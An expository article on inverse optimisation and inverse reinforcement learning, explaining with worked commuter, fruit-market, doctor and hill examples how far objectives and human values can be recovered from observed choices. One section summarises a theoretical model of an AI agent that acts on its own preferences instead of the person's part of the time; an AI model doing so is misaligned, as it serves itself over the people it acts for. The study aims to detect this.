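# Inverse optimisation and the learning of human values from choices: what can and cannot be recovered

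## What it means to infer an objective from choices

Inverse optimisation works backwards from a decision to the objective behind it. Suppose a commuter can reach her office on a direct train in 36 minutes, or on two shorter trains that take 35 minutes on average and only 30 when she catches the connection. She takes the direct train every morning. Perhaps she dislikes changing trains, or cannot risk an occasional missed connection. She may believe, wrongly, that the connection fails often, or she may never have looked at the timetable. An observer who sees only which train she boards has to choose among these explanations, which imply quite different things about what she wants.

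The usual problem, called the forward problem, is to find the best decision given a known objective and known constraints. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, write it as minimising a function f(x, θ) over the decisions x that the constraints allow, where θ is the set of numbers that determине the objective. The inverse problem starts from an observed decision and looks for values of θ that would make it optimal or nearly optimal. For the commuter, θ could hold one weight for each minute of travel and another for each change of train. The direct train is the best choice whenever a change bothers her at least as much as one extra minute, so her choice is consistent with a range of weights. Chan and colleagues list route choice, electricity consumption and medical treatment among the decisions studied this way.

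Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is inverse optimisation for sequences of actions. AI researchers took it up partly so that machines could learn human values, meaning what people care about for its own sake rather than what they happen to choose.

### The parts of a decision problem

A journey with a connection involves more than one decision, and chance affects it. Such problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. The states are the situations the commuter can be in, the actions are what she can do in each state, and the dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and we assume she tries to maximise the long-run total. For now, we also assume that she cares only about time and money, both measured in minutes and counted as negative because they are losses.

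| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Direct train | Office | −36 |
| Home | First of two trains | Interchange, in time (probability 0.8) or late (0.2) | −15 |
| Interchange, in time | Board the connection | Office | −15 |
| Interchange, late | Wait for the next train | Office | −40 |
| Interchange, late | Taxi | Office | −50 |

The taxi takes only 20 minutes, but she dislikes paying the fare as much as she would dislike another 30 minutes of travel. The last part of the model is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. Here γ = 0.9. A commute is short enough not to need discounting, but in problems with no natural end, the total reward could grow without limit if later rewards were not discounted.

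A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Take the two trains, and wait if the connection has gone" is a policy. The value of a state, V, is the total discounted reward expected from that state onwards under a given policy. The action value, Q, is the same total for someone who takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards. With stars for the best possible policy, and s′ for the next state,

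Q*(s, a) = the expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′)].

At the interchange, V* is −15 if she is in time and −40 if she is late, because waiting is better than taking the taxi. The two-train route from home is worth −15 + 0.9 × (0.8 × −15 + 0.2 × −40) = −33, and the direct train is worth −36. A commuter who has this reward function and makes no mistakes would take the two-train route.

The real traveller takes the direct train, and several revisions to the model would explain her choice. If she counts each change of trains as 10 extra minutes, the value of the two-train route falls to −43, below that of the direct train. If her reward matches the table but she believes she will miss the connection four times in ten, she values the two-train route at −37.5, which is also below the direct train. The first revision alters her reward and the second alters her beliefs about the dynamics, but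 both predict that she will take the direct train.

She may also just choose badly now and then. Any inference from actions to rewards needs a behavioural model, the assumed link between a person's reward function and what they do. The simplest such model has people always taking an action with the highest Q*. A popular alternative is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

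P(a in state s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. A larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 0.5, the commuter of the table would take the direct train, at a cost of 3 minutes, on about 18% of mornings. When late at the interchange she would take the taxi, at a cost of 10, less than once in a hundred times. So mistakes are random under this model, and costly ones are rare. Five direct trains in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 5,000, and an observer who trusted the model would conclude that the table has her reward wrong. But a false belief about the connection would repeat itself every morning too, and the model has no place for it.

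In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a similar pair of train routes to illustrate that choices may also reflect limited planning ability. A traveller with this limitation may choose the direct line because less can go wrong on it, even where a perfect planner would change trains. Skalse and Abate regard all the standard behavioural models as simple forms of noisy optimality, and the real relation between preferences and behaviour as far more complicated.

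### Three aims for the same data

How much this matters depends on what the observer wants. A transport planner may only want to predict which train the commuter will take. A booking assistant should choose trains for her as well as she would herself. Someone who has to decide on her behalf in situations she has never faced needs to know what she cares about. All three could run the same algorithm on the same record of journeys, but they would judge the result by different tests.

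When the goal is prediction, researchers test the model on choices it has not seen. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) fitted a model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers, then tested whether it could predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself from a partly completed trip. A much larger study, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), used 110 million training routes from people navigating with the app. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. Worldwide, the learned reward predicted 49.6% of car trips correctly, compared with 38.9% for proposing the fastest route and 42.8% when hand-tuned penalties for such things as U-turns and unpaved roads were added to that method.

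These are good results for prediction, but they do not establish what drivers want. In Nottingham, the study's map data wrongly marked a stretch of road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers went through it anyway, so the algorithm assigned the gated stretch a large positive reward. This reward improves the predictions by cancelling the map error, but it does not show that drivers value the gate. The authors accept that their method will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

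If the aim is instead to act as well as the chooser, we measure how much worse the resulting policy does by the chooser's own reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an algorithm can come close to an expert's performance on this measure even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. Likewise, a booking assistant that puts the commuter on the direct train succeeds if she is no worse off than when she booked for herself, even if it doesn't know whether she hates changing trains or mistrusts the connection.

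Only the third aim requires the inferred reward itself to be right. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this aim from mimicking or predicting behaviour. They don't require the learner to find the reward's units, since an agent behaves the same whether it counts its rewards in dollars or cents. Otherwise, the inferred reward should agree with the true reward about what to do in other environments as well as the observed one.

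Suppose the railway promises to hold the connecting train, and the commuter believes the promise. The two-train route now costs 28.5. If she had avoided it only for fear of missing the connection, she will switch to it. If each change of train costs her 10, the route comes to 38.5 and she will stay on the direct train. Both explanations fitted her past choices perfectly, and testing them on more mornings of the same kind could not have distinguished them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2021) compares reward functions directly, using a distance that limits the regret (how much less a policy achieves, by the true reward, than the best policy would) even when the dynamics change. This test requires a known true reward, which researchers have in a simulation but not for a commuter.

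*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that when several rewards are compatible with the data, the most useful reward depends on the application and may not even be among them. Using such a reward makes sense if the aim is good performance, but it would be odd if the aim is to learn what the commuter cares about.

### A short history

Economists were the first to study this problem. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding consumer theory on observable purchases, without assuming anything about the satisfaction buyers feel. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase counts as evidence that they prefer the first, and their later purchases ought to be consistent with that preference. This approach, later called revealed preference, deals mostly with single choices, while inverse reinforcement learning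 (IRL) deals with sequences in which each action changes what is possible next.

Control engineers studied the question for machines. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, recovered, in some simple cases, the criteria that make a given policy optimal under given constraints. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, sought all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. For linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses, he proved that a stable control law is optimal for some index exactly when its feedback does not amplify the effect of variations in the components at any frequency. Some control laws fail this condition, so calling a law "optimal" in this sense is informative.

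Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, pointed out that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some loss function. Calling a system optimal therefore conveys nothing unless the analyst limits which loss functions to consider, and an inferred objective always depends in part on those limits. Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply Kalman's method to people, and asked what criterion, if any, a human operator optimises. Their calculations on existing models of human operators were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea that operators optimise something.

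The question entered machine learning with Stuart Russell's three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The main difficulty they reported was that this set is large, and they gave three algorithms that use rules of thumb to choose one function from it. They intended this work for learning a skill from an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

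### Why infer a reward instead of writing one

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, are interested in inferring objectives largely because specifying them by hand is difficult. Obermayer and Muckler had already described engineers who tried one performance index after another until the machine did something they judged good. They called defining optimality mathematically an obligation that the engineer "can only imperfectly fulfill". Abbeel and Ng gave the example of driving, since few drivers could say exactly how they trade one consideration against another. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, add the example of training a language model to be always polite, where it is very hard to write a reward that a system cannot maximise in some unintended way.

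Omissions from the written reward are a particular worry. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, observe that designers write a reward with certain training scenarios in mind and check that it works there. In their example, the designer did not think of lava, so the reward gives the robot no reason to avoid it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, note that a designer must specify both what the system should do and what it should leave alone, and that the second list is much longer. People forget the items on that list because the world already satisfies those preferences.

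Behaviour, on the other hand, is plentiful. The Google study drew its millions of routes from two weeks of ordinary navigation, and nobody had to explain which roads they preferred. Shah and colleagues go further and treat the state of a room or a street as evidence of preferences, since the people who use it have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a machine could learn preferences from such evidence, it would no longer be limited to what its designer could imagine.

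*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines the alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the payoff of both, but the robot does not initially know that function and has to learn about it to be useful. Copying the human would not be enough, because the robot may have different actions available and may face situations that the human never demonstrated.

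The last attraction of rewards is that they might carry over to new situations. If an office moves, a policy for reaching the old location is of little help, but a dislike of changing trains still applies. The Google system depends on this, since it learns one reward for each stretch of road and reuses it for every destination, whereas a learned policy would need separate instructions for each destination. When the researchers applied the reward from one region to another, accuracy dropped, and they took this as a sign that drivers in different places have different preferences. That may be so, but accuracy could also drop if the reward had absorbed peculiarities of the local data, as happened with the gate in Nottingham.

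## Inverse optimisation: the set of objectives a choice allows

How much a choice reveals is easiest to work out for a single decision in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. Suppose a woman has £10 to spend on fruit for jam. Cherries and apples both cost £1 a kilo, and the stall has only 6 kilos of cherries. If she buys x₁ kilos of cherries and x₂ kilos of apples, she has to keep to

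x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 6 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10.

We assume that each kilo of cherries is worth c₁ to her and each kilo of apples c₂, so she maximises c₁x₁ + c₂x₂. She buys all 6 kilos of cherries and spends the other £4 on apples. The inverse problem is to find the values of c₁ and c₂ that make this purchase, (6, 4), the best one available to her.

Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in a paper also titled *Inverse Optimization*, solved this problem for linear objectives and constraints in general. They start from a guess at the objective and find the smallest change that makes a given decision optimal. This requires first describing every objective under which the decision is optimal, and that description is the more important result here.

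### The cone of compatible objectives

We can write each constraint as aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. The vector aᵢ is the constraint's normal, which is perpendicular to the constraint's boundary and points out of the permitted region. The normal of x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10 is (1, 1), and that of x₁ ≤ 6 is (1, 0). The constraint x₁ ≥ 0 is the same as −x₁ ≤ 0, so its normal is (−1, 0).

Now suppose the objective c is a sum of these normals with multipliers λᵢ, none of them negative: c = Σ λᵢaᵢ. Then every permitted decision x satisfies

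c·x = Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·x) ≤ Σ λᵢbᵢ.

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the value of any permitted decision. The observed decision x⁰ attains this bound exactly when λᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ·x⁰) = 0 for every constraint, a condition called complementary slackness. Any constraint that x⁰ satisfies with strict inequality must then have a multiplier of zero, so x⁰ is optimal whenever c is a non-negative combination of the normals of the binding constraints, the ones that x⁰ meets with equality. Conversely, by the duality theorem of linear programming, such multipliers exist for every objective under which x⁰ is optimal, so the compatible objectives are exactly these combinations. They form a cone, meaning that adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another.

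At (6, 4) the binding constraints are the stock of cherries and the budget, so

c = λ₁(1, 0) + λ₂(1, 1) = (λ₁ + λ₂, λ₂).

Since neither multiplier can be negative, this means c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ 0. The purchase shows only that a kilo of cherries is worth at least as much to her as a kilo of apples. She may value cherries a hundred times as highly as apples, or value the two equally, or have no use for apples and have bought them only because she had £4 left.

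The cone also contains (0, 0), the objective of someone who does not care what she buys. Analysts exclude it by fixing the scale, for instance by making the weights sum to 1. This loses nothing, because multiplying an objective by a positive number never changes a choice. Only the ratio c₁/c₂ remains unknown.

Ahuja and Orlin's method picks the point of the cone closest to the analyst's initial guess. Suppose the analyst guessed (1, 2), meaning that apples are worth twice as much as cherries. The purchase rules this out. If we minimise the largest change to either weight, the nearest compatible objective is (1.5, 1.5). If we minimise the sum of the two changes, every objective with equal weights from (1, 1) to (2, 2) is equally close. Ahuja and Orlin proved that both versions are linear programs, so they are easy to solve. But in both, the answer lies on the edge of the cone, where the woman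 is indifferent between the fruits. This is a result of the analyst's guess, since her purchase is just as compatible with cherries being worth five times as much as apples.

Several objectives can fit the same choice, and sometimes this does no harm. Chan and colleagues distinguish applications that estimate an objective from those that design one. Setting road tolls, an example Ahuja and Orlin discuss, is a design problem. A planner knows which pattern of traffic would minimise total travel costs and wants the smallest tolls that lead drivers to choose it. Any tolls that do this are satisfactory, because there is no true toll to discover. Ahuja and Orlin also describe an estimation problem, in which geologists observe when earthquake waves arrive at monitoring stations, assume that the waves took the quickest path, and infer the transmission time through each block of ground. Those times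 have true values, so an arbitrary compatible answer could be badly wrong, and the same is true when learning what someone wants.

### Why new prices help and repetition does not

If the jam maker comes back the next week, finds the same prices and stock, and again buys (6, 4), the same constraints bind and we derive the same cone. A thousand such visits would convince us that her purchase was not an accident, but they would not rule out any ratio above 1.

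Now suppose cherries go up to £2 a kilo, so her budget becomes 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, and she buys 10 kilos of apples. The binding constraints at (0, 10) are the new budget, with normal (2, 1), and x₁ ≥ 0, with normal (−1, 0). The non-negative combinations of these normals are the objectives with c₁ ≤ 2c₂ and c₂ ≥ 0. An objective that explains both purchases must lie in both cones, so a kilo of cherries is worth between one and two kilos of apples to her.

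At a third market, cherries cost £1.50 a kilo, apples cost £1 a kilo, and she has £9. She can afford 6 kilos of cherries, worth 6c₁ to her, or 9 kilos of apples, worth 9c₂. She should buy cherries if c₁/c₂ is above 1.5 and apples if it is below, and her two past purchases are consistent with either. A ratio of 1.8 fits both purchases, so an assistant might settle on it and buy her cherries. If the true ratio is 1.2, those cherries are worth 7.2 to her (counting a kilo of apples as 1), whereas the apples would have been worth 9.

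In many other markets the assistant would be sure to choose correctly. With apples at £1, all the compatible objectives favour apples if cherries cost more than £2, and cherries if they cost less than £1. So when an objective is partially identified, meaning that the data narrow it to a set, we may be able to answer one question with certainty but not another. We can use the same reasoning to choose the next observation. Watching her shop with cherries at £1.50 would halve the range of ratios, and nine further prices, each at the middle of the remaining range, would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Watching her shop with cherries at £5 would be useless, because we already know she would buy apples.

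*From Non-Identifiability to Goal-Integrated Decision-Making in Parametric Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) proves that decisions made under a fixed set of constraints can leave more than one objective possible, even after the analyst has fixed the scale. This happens whenever the optimal decisions in the data all share two binding constraints whose normals point in different directions. Regularisation, which here means accepting decisions that only approximately satisfy the optimality conditions, makes the computation more stable. A corollary shows that it cannot resolve the ambiguity, because relaxing the conditions can add possible objectives but cannot rule any out.

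The first version of the paper called non-identifiability "the generic case", even with several observations. The November 2026 revision has a new title and puts more emphasis on what an analyst can recover. It considers one decision-maker who faces the same problem many times. For almost every linear objective, the best decision in such a problem is a single corner of the permitted region, and further observations do not shrink the cone of objectives belonging to that corner. This result does not cover the jam maker's second market, because the price had changed. The revised paper states this restriction and refers readers with data from varying problems to other methods.

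### When the choices are noisy

Records of real choices seldom fit a simple objective exactly, because people miscount, hurry or change their minds, and the model may also be wrong. The analyst therefore needs to measure how badly an objective fits, and there are two natural ways to do so. Loss in decisions is the distance between the person's choice and the best choice under that objective. Loss in objectives is the difference in value between those two choices, as measured by the objective.

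The two can favour different answers. Suppose the jam maker, at the original stall, buys 1 kilo of cherries and 9 of apples, and we are comparing two explanations. In one, a kilo of cherries is worth 1.01 and a kilo of apples 1. Her best purchase would have been (6, 4), worth 10.06, and the one she made is worth 10.01, so she gave up only half a per cent. In the other, apples are worth three times as much as cherries. Then she should have bought (0, 10), worth 30, and got 28, giving up nearly 7%. Loss in objectives favours the explanation with near-indifference. Yet that explanation predicted 6 kilos of cherries and she bought 1, while the rival was out by a single kilo of each fruit. (Complete indifference would fit perfectly on either measure, as it fits any purchase that spends the whole £10.)

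Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, argue for loss in decisions. They model each observation as an optimal decision plus random noise that averages to zero. They prove that, under this model, two established methods based on loss in objectives converge to wrong answers however much data the analyst collects. This happens because noise moves the decision, and the same movement can change the objective value a lot or hardly at all, depending on its direction and on the constraints. Their method avoids this bias, but they show that minimising the loss in decisions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, even though the same problem without noise is tractable.

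Their proof applies only to the kind of noise they assume. That assumption fits a shopper whose purchases were recorded carelessly better than one who stops comparing once she has found something nearly as good as the best. The second shopper may end up many kilos from the optimum while losing hardly any value. Boltzmann-rational choice is closer to her case, because the probability of a mistake depends on how much value it loses. Choosing a loss function is therefore part of choosing a behavioural model.

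Aswani and colleagues also distinguish two standards for judging an estimate as data accumulate. An estimate is risk consistent if its predictions become as good as the chosen type of model allows. It is estimation consistent if it converges to the true parameters, which requires that the model be correct and the parameters identifiable. The parameters are identifiable if, for every wrong value, conditions under which that value predicts a different decision from the true one occur with positive probability. One of their examples is a homeowner who sets an air conditioner each day. The unknowns are her preferred temperature and how she weighs comfort against energy use, and the problem she faces changes with the weather.

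Suppose the jam maker's stall never changes and she always aims at (6, 4), but we record her purchases with some error. A ratio of 2 will then predict them as well as any estimate could, even if the true ratio is 5. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation in Inverse Linear Optimization* (Babier, Chan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the identifiability condition often fails when nothing in the problem varies between observations. Whatever the true objective is, it shares an optimal corner with an objective equal to the normal of one of the constraints. The objectives (1, 0) and (1, 1) are both examples at (6, 4).

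Even varied, noise-free data guarantee good predictions before they guarantee the right parameters. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions that are exactly optimal in changing contexts. With d unknown parameters and T observations, it proves a bound on generalisation error that holds with high probability and shrinks in proportion to d/T. The bound applies to new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones. If the jam maker only visits markets where cherries cost less than £1 or more than £2, we will soon predict her purchases there without error but still not know what she would do at £1.50.

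### Recovering the decision instead

Ahmadi and colleagues respond to this ambiguity by estimating a decision together with the cone of objectives that would explain it. Their pooled inverse optimisation takes many noisy records of one person facing one fixed problem. Among the decisions that are optimal under some non-zero objective, it looks for the one closest to all the records. If the analyst measures closeness by squared distance, only the average of the records matters, so the size of the estimation problem doesn't depend on how many records there are.

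The revised paper bounds the error in the pooled decision for a finite number of records. A short argument shows why this is possible for squared distance. If the noise in one record has typical size σ, the average of K independent records typically lies about σ/√K from the true decision. The pooled decision is the point nearest to this average among all those that some objective makes optimal. The true decision is one of these points, so the pooled decision is at least as close to the average as the true one is, and the two are typically at most about 2σ/√K apart. Quadrupling the number of records halves this bound, but it does not narrow the range of objectives in a comparable way.

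Noise can make that range look narrower than it is. Suppose the jam maker wants cherries three times as much as apples and always intends to buy (6, 4), but our records average (5.8, 4.1). The nearest point that could be optimal for some objective is (5.85, 4.15), which lies on the budget line but short of the limit on cherries. Only one constraint binds there, so the cone is the single direction (1, 1), and we would report that she values the fruits exactly equally. If we then optimised this objective, every purchase on the budget line would be optimal, and a computer might well return 10 kilos of apples and no cherries.

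Ahmadi and colleagues' simulations show both effects. They generated problems with ten-dimensional decisions and gave each method four to seven noisy records. In one setting with moderate noise and a single best corner, the pooled decision had a median error of 0.90, summed over all ten dimensions, against 1.94 for the average decision that a standard method imputes. When they optimised the standard method's objective from scratch, the median error was 53, and the pooled method's objective did about as badly. In the settings where a single corner was best, the reported cone contained the true objective at most 6% of the time. They therefore added a step that rounds the decision to a nearby corner. In these settings, rounding found the exact decision in 98 to 100% of cases at the lowest noise level, but only 11 to 15% at the highest.

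Ahmadi and colleagues also ran the method on the recorded diets of 243 American women aged 51 to 75 with hypertension and either prediabetes or diabetes. Each woman had described everything she ate on one or two days, which the researchers converted into servings of 38 food groups. A permitted diet had to meet the nutrient goals of DASH, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure. No woman's average day met them, so the method returned the nearest diet that did, removing a median of 53% of the recorded servings and adding 7.8 others. The researchers call this a projection onto the permitted diets and do not claim that the women were aiming for the diets it returned. A cone computed this way would describe someone choosing among diets that satisfy DASH, which these women were not doing. It would also be unstable, because when the researchers used each day separately for the 217 women who had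 described two, the same nutrient limits were binding on both days for only 14% of them.

### What consistent purchases prove

The argument so far has relied heavily on the assumption that every kilo is worth the same as the last. Economists ask what purchases reveal when the objective, which they call a utility function, may have almost any shape. Under Samuelson's revealed preference, a shopper prefers the basket she buys to any other she could have afforded, and the preference is strict if the other would have cost less. A record of purchases is consistent if, whenever a chain of such preferences leads from basket A to basket B, B is not strictly revealed preferred to A.

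A shopper can fail this test with two purchases. Suppose the jam maker has £10 and buys 4 kilos of cherries and 2 of apples when cherries cost £2 and apples £1. Then the prices swap, and she buys 2 kilos of cherries and 4 of apples. Each time the other basket would have cost only £8. No utility function on which more fruit is better can explain both purchases.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases is consistent exactly when some utility function makes every purchase in it optimal, on the condition that more is better. He showed how to build one. For each purchase t, with prices pₜ and basket xₜ, find a utility level Uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra pound at that moment, such that

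Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.

These numbers exist if and only if the record is consistent. When they exist, the function u(x) = minₜ [Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)] explains every purchase. This function is continuous, increasing and concave (concavity roughly means that extra fruit brings diminishing returns). If any increasing function fits a finite record of this kind, one with all three properties fits too, so the record can never show that someone's utility lacks them.

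Passing the test shows that the shopper behaves as if she were maximising something. How hard the test is to pass depends on her budgets. If prices never change and she has more to spend each time, her budget lines never cross, and she will pass whatever she buys, provided she spends all her money.

Passing the test also leaves infinitely many utility functions. Some rank all baskets alike and differ only in their units or spacing, but others imply different preferences. Suppose the stall has plenty of cherries, and she buys (6, 4) when both fruits cost £1 a kilo and (0, 10) when cherries cost £2, with £10 to spend each time. Under one function, a kilo of cherries is always worth the same as a kilo of apples. Under another, each of the first 6 kilos of cherries is worth twice as much as a kilo of apples, and any further kilo is worth the same. Neither function ranks anything she could have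 afforded above what she bought. But if cherries cost £1.50 and she had £9, she would buy only apples under the first function and only cherries under the second. With no limit on cherries, a linear objective would let her mix the fruits at equal prices only if she valued them equally. Assuming linearity would therefore have fixed the ratio of their values at exactly 1, but that precision would have come from our assumption. A function that fits her choices may still not describe what she cares about, and philosophers have long criticised economists for inferring preferences from choices too quickly.

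### When an AI agent does the choosing

A person's preferences are harder to infer from choices that someone else makes for them. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) considers an AI agent that chooses on behalf of a person and asks whether its choices show whose preferences it follows. In the model, the agent follows the person's preferences with probability α, called its compliance, and otherwise follows its own. Alignment is a separate quantity, the similarity between the two sets of preferences. Under either set, the agent chooses by the Luce rule, which gives every option a positive weight and selects it with probability proportional to that weight. The Boltzmann-rational model is a Luce rule whose weights are exponentials of the action values.

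Under a single Luce rule, the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. A mixture of two rules generally breaks this property, which makes it possible to test for a mixture. Suppose an agent makes bookings for the commuter. Her weights for the direct train, the two trains and a taxi are 4, 1 and 1, the agent's own weights are 1, 1 and 4, and α is one half. When only the train routes are available, the agent books the direct one 65% of the time and the other 35%, so the odds are about 1.9 to 1. When the taxi is added, it books them 42% and 17% of the time, and the odds rise to 2.5 to 1. The taxi mostly replaces train bookings that the agent would have made on its own preferences, so the remaining train bookings reflect the commuter's preferences more strongly.

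Suleymanov proves that such shifts in the odds are enough to recover the agent's compliance and both sets of preferences if we can observe both the person's own choices and the agent's. Without these shifts, the data can be ambiguous, because an agent that shares the person's preferences will make the same choices as one that has quite different preferences but always complies. A small fall in compliance would hardly matter with the first agent but could do serious harm with the second.

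If we see only the agent's choices, we need at least four options. We can then nearly always recover how far apart the two sets of preferences are, but not which set belongs to the person, because swapping the sets and replacing α by 1 − α gives the same behaviour. As in the fruit market, all the information comes from changing what is on offer. The results are theoretical and rely on the person following the Luce rule. But a person's odds of choosing one option over another can shift when a new option closely resembles one of them, as when a second bus draws riders mainly from the first. An observer could mistake this shift for a second set of preferences.

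### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

Variation in things other than prices can also be useful. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study yes-or-no decisions in which the person does not know the right answer. Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If correct decisions have zero loss and the scale is fixed, treating someone who is not having a heart attack has loss c, and failing to treat someone who is has loss 1 − c. The number c is between 0 and 1 and is all we want to learn about the doctor's priorities.

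A doctor assigns a loss of c to an unnecessary treatment and 1 − c to a missed heart attack. If a patient's symptoms imply a probability q of a heart attack, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating. Treating is at least as good exactly when q ≥ c, so a doctor who minimises expected loss treats everyone whose risk is at least c. We can therefore infer c from the risk at which she starts treating. If she starts at 10%, she regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

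Suppose a perfect test tells her who is having a heart attack. Every doctor would then treat those patients and no others, whatever her c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can estimate c with any useful precision in this case, however many decisions it is given. Patients whose condition is obvious are like cherries at £5, while each uncertain patient is like a new price in the fruit market, because whether a doctor treats that patient can depend on her c.

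How many decisions we need depends on how often the doctor faces close calls. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how densely patients' risks are distributed near the threshold. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients have risks near the threshold, we need about 740. Laidlaw and Russell show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

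The method can also allow for some systematic mistakes. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. If we know this, we can calculate the risk given those two measurements alone, find the threshold as before, and recover c with the same formula. If we know only that she ignores part of the record, we also have to work out which part. This is possible under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The method fails for other kinds of imperfection. If we assume only that the doctor's expected cost is close to the minimum, even an unlimited number of decisions will not identify c.

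The results also assume that we know how symptoms relate to heart attacks and that the doctor minimises expected cost, though Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people often depart from expected-cost reasoning. The inference also depends on the doctor's beliefs about risk. If she starts treating patients when their risk reaches 10% because she thinks it is 20%, her true c is 0.2 but we will infer 0.1. We would conclude that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it only four times as bad.

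## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring rewards from sequences of actions

In the fruit market and the emergency room, we could interpret each decision by its own result. But people also take actions for what they make possible later. Suppose a woman spends her free time on a hill. Each hour, if she is in the valley, she can stay there or climb to the slope. From the slope she can climb to the summit or turn back, and from the summit she always returns to the valley. We see her climb at every opportunity. She may enjoy the slope, or she may only put up with it for the view from the summit.

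Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has to allow for both explanations. In the basic problem, we know the dynamics, the discount factor (0.9 again) and her whole policy.

### When a policy is optimal

Let R be the list of rewards for arriving in each state. Let P_π be a table with one row for each state, giving the probabilities of the next state under the observed policy π. Let P_a be the corresponding table for taking action a in every state.

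Arriving in a state is worth the reward there plus the discounted rewards that follow under π. We can write this for all states at once as

W = R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + … = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix sums the series just as 1/(1 − γ) sums 1 + γ + γ² + …. Each of its rows holds the expected number of visits to every state from some starting point, with later visits discounted.

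If we average W over the states that action a may lead to, we get P_aW, the action values of a under π. Always following π is worth P_πW. An optimal policy leaves nothing to gain from a single departure, so P_πW must be at least as large as P_aW in every state:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Conversely, if no single departure from π brings a gain, no plan with several departures does either. The last departure in such a plan gains nothing, so we can drop it without loss, then drop the one before, and so on until only π is left. Discounting makes departures in the distant future negligible, so the argument also covers plans that never end. Ng and Russell give the condition that no single departure brings a gain in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The inequalities are linear in R, so the compatible rewards form a cone, as they did for the jam maker.

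On the hill, we can set the reward for the valley to 0, because adding the same amount to every state changes no decision. Let s be the reward on the slope and t the reward at the summit. Multiplying out the matrices gives an advantage of 0.37s + 0.33t for setting out from the valley and 0.70t − 0.33s for climbing on from the slope. Neither advantage can be negative. If we fix the scale by setting t = 1, then s can be anything from −0.9 to about 2.1. She may dislike the slope nearly as much as she likes the summit, or like it twice as much as the summit. If s were above the upper limit, she would turn back before the summit to reach the slope again sooner.

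This range also depends on the discount factor. If we had assumed 0.5 instead of 0.9, the lower limit would have been −0.5, because someone who cares less about the future would put up with less for a view an hour away.

### Choosing one reward with a margin and a penalty

If R = 0, both sides of every inequality are 0, so caring about nothing fits any policy, just as it fitted any purchase. Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences of their own. They favoured rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards. As Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem, the algorithm maximises

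Σ (value of the observed action − value of the best alternative) − λ Σ |R|,

where both sums run over the states, subject to the optimality condition and a limit on the size of each reward. This is a linear program, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

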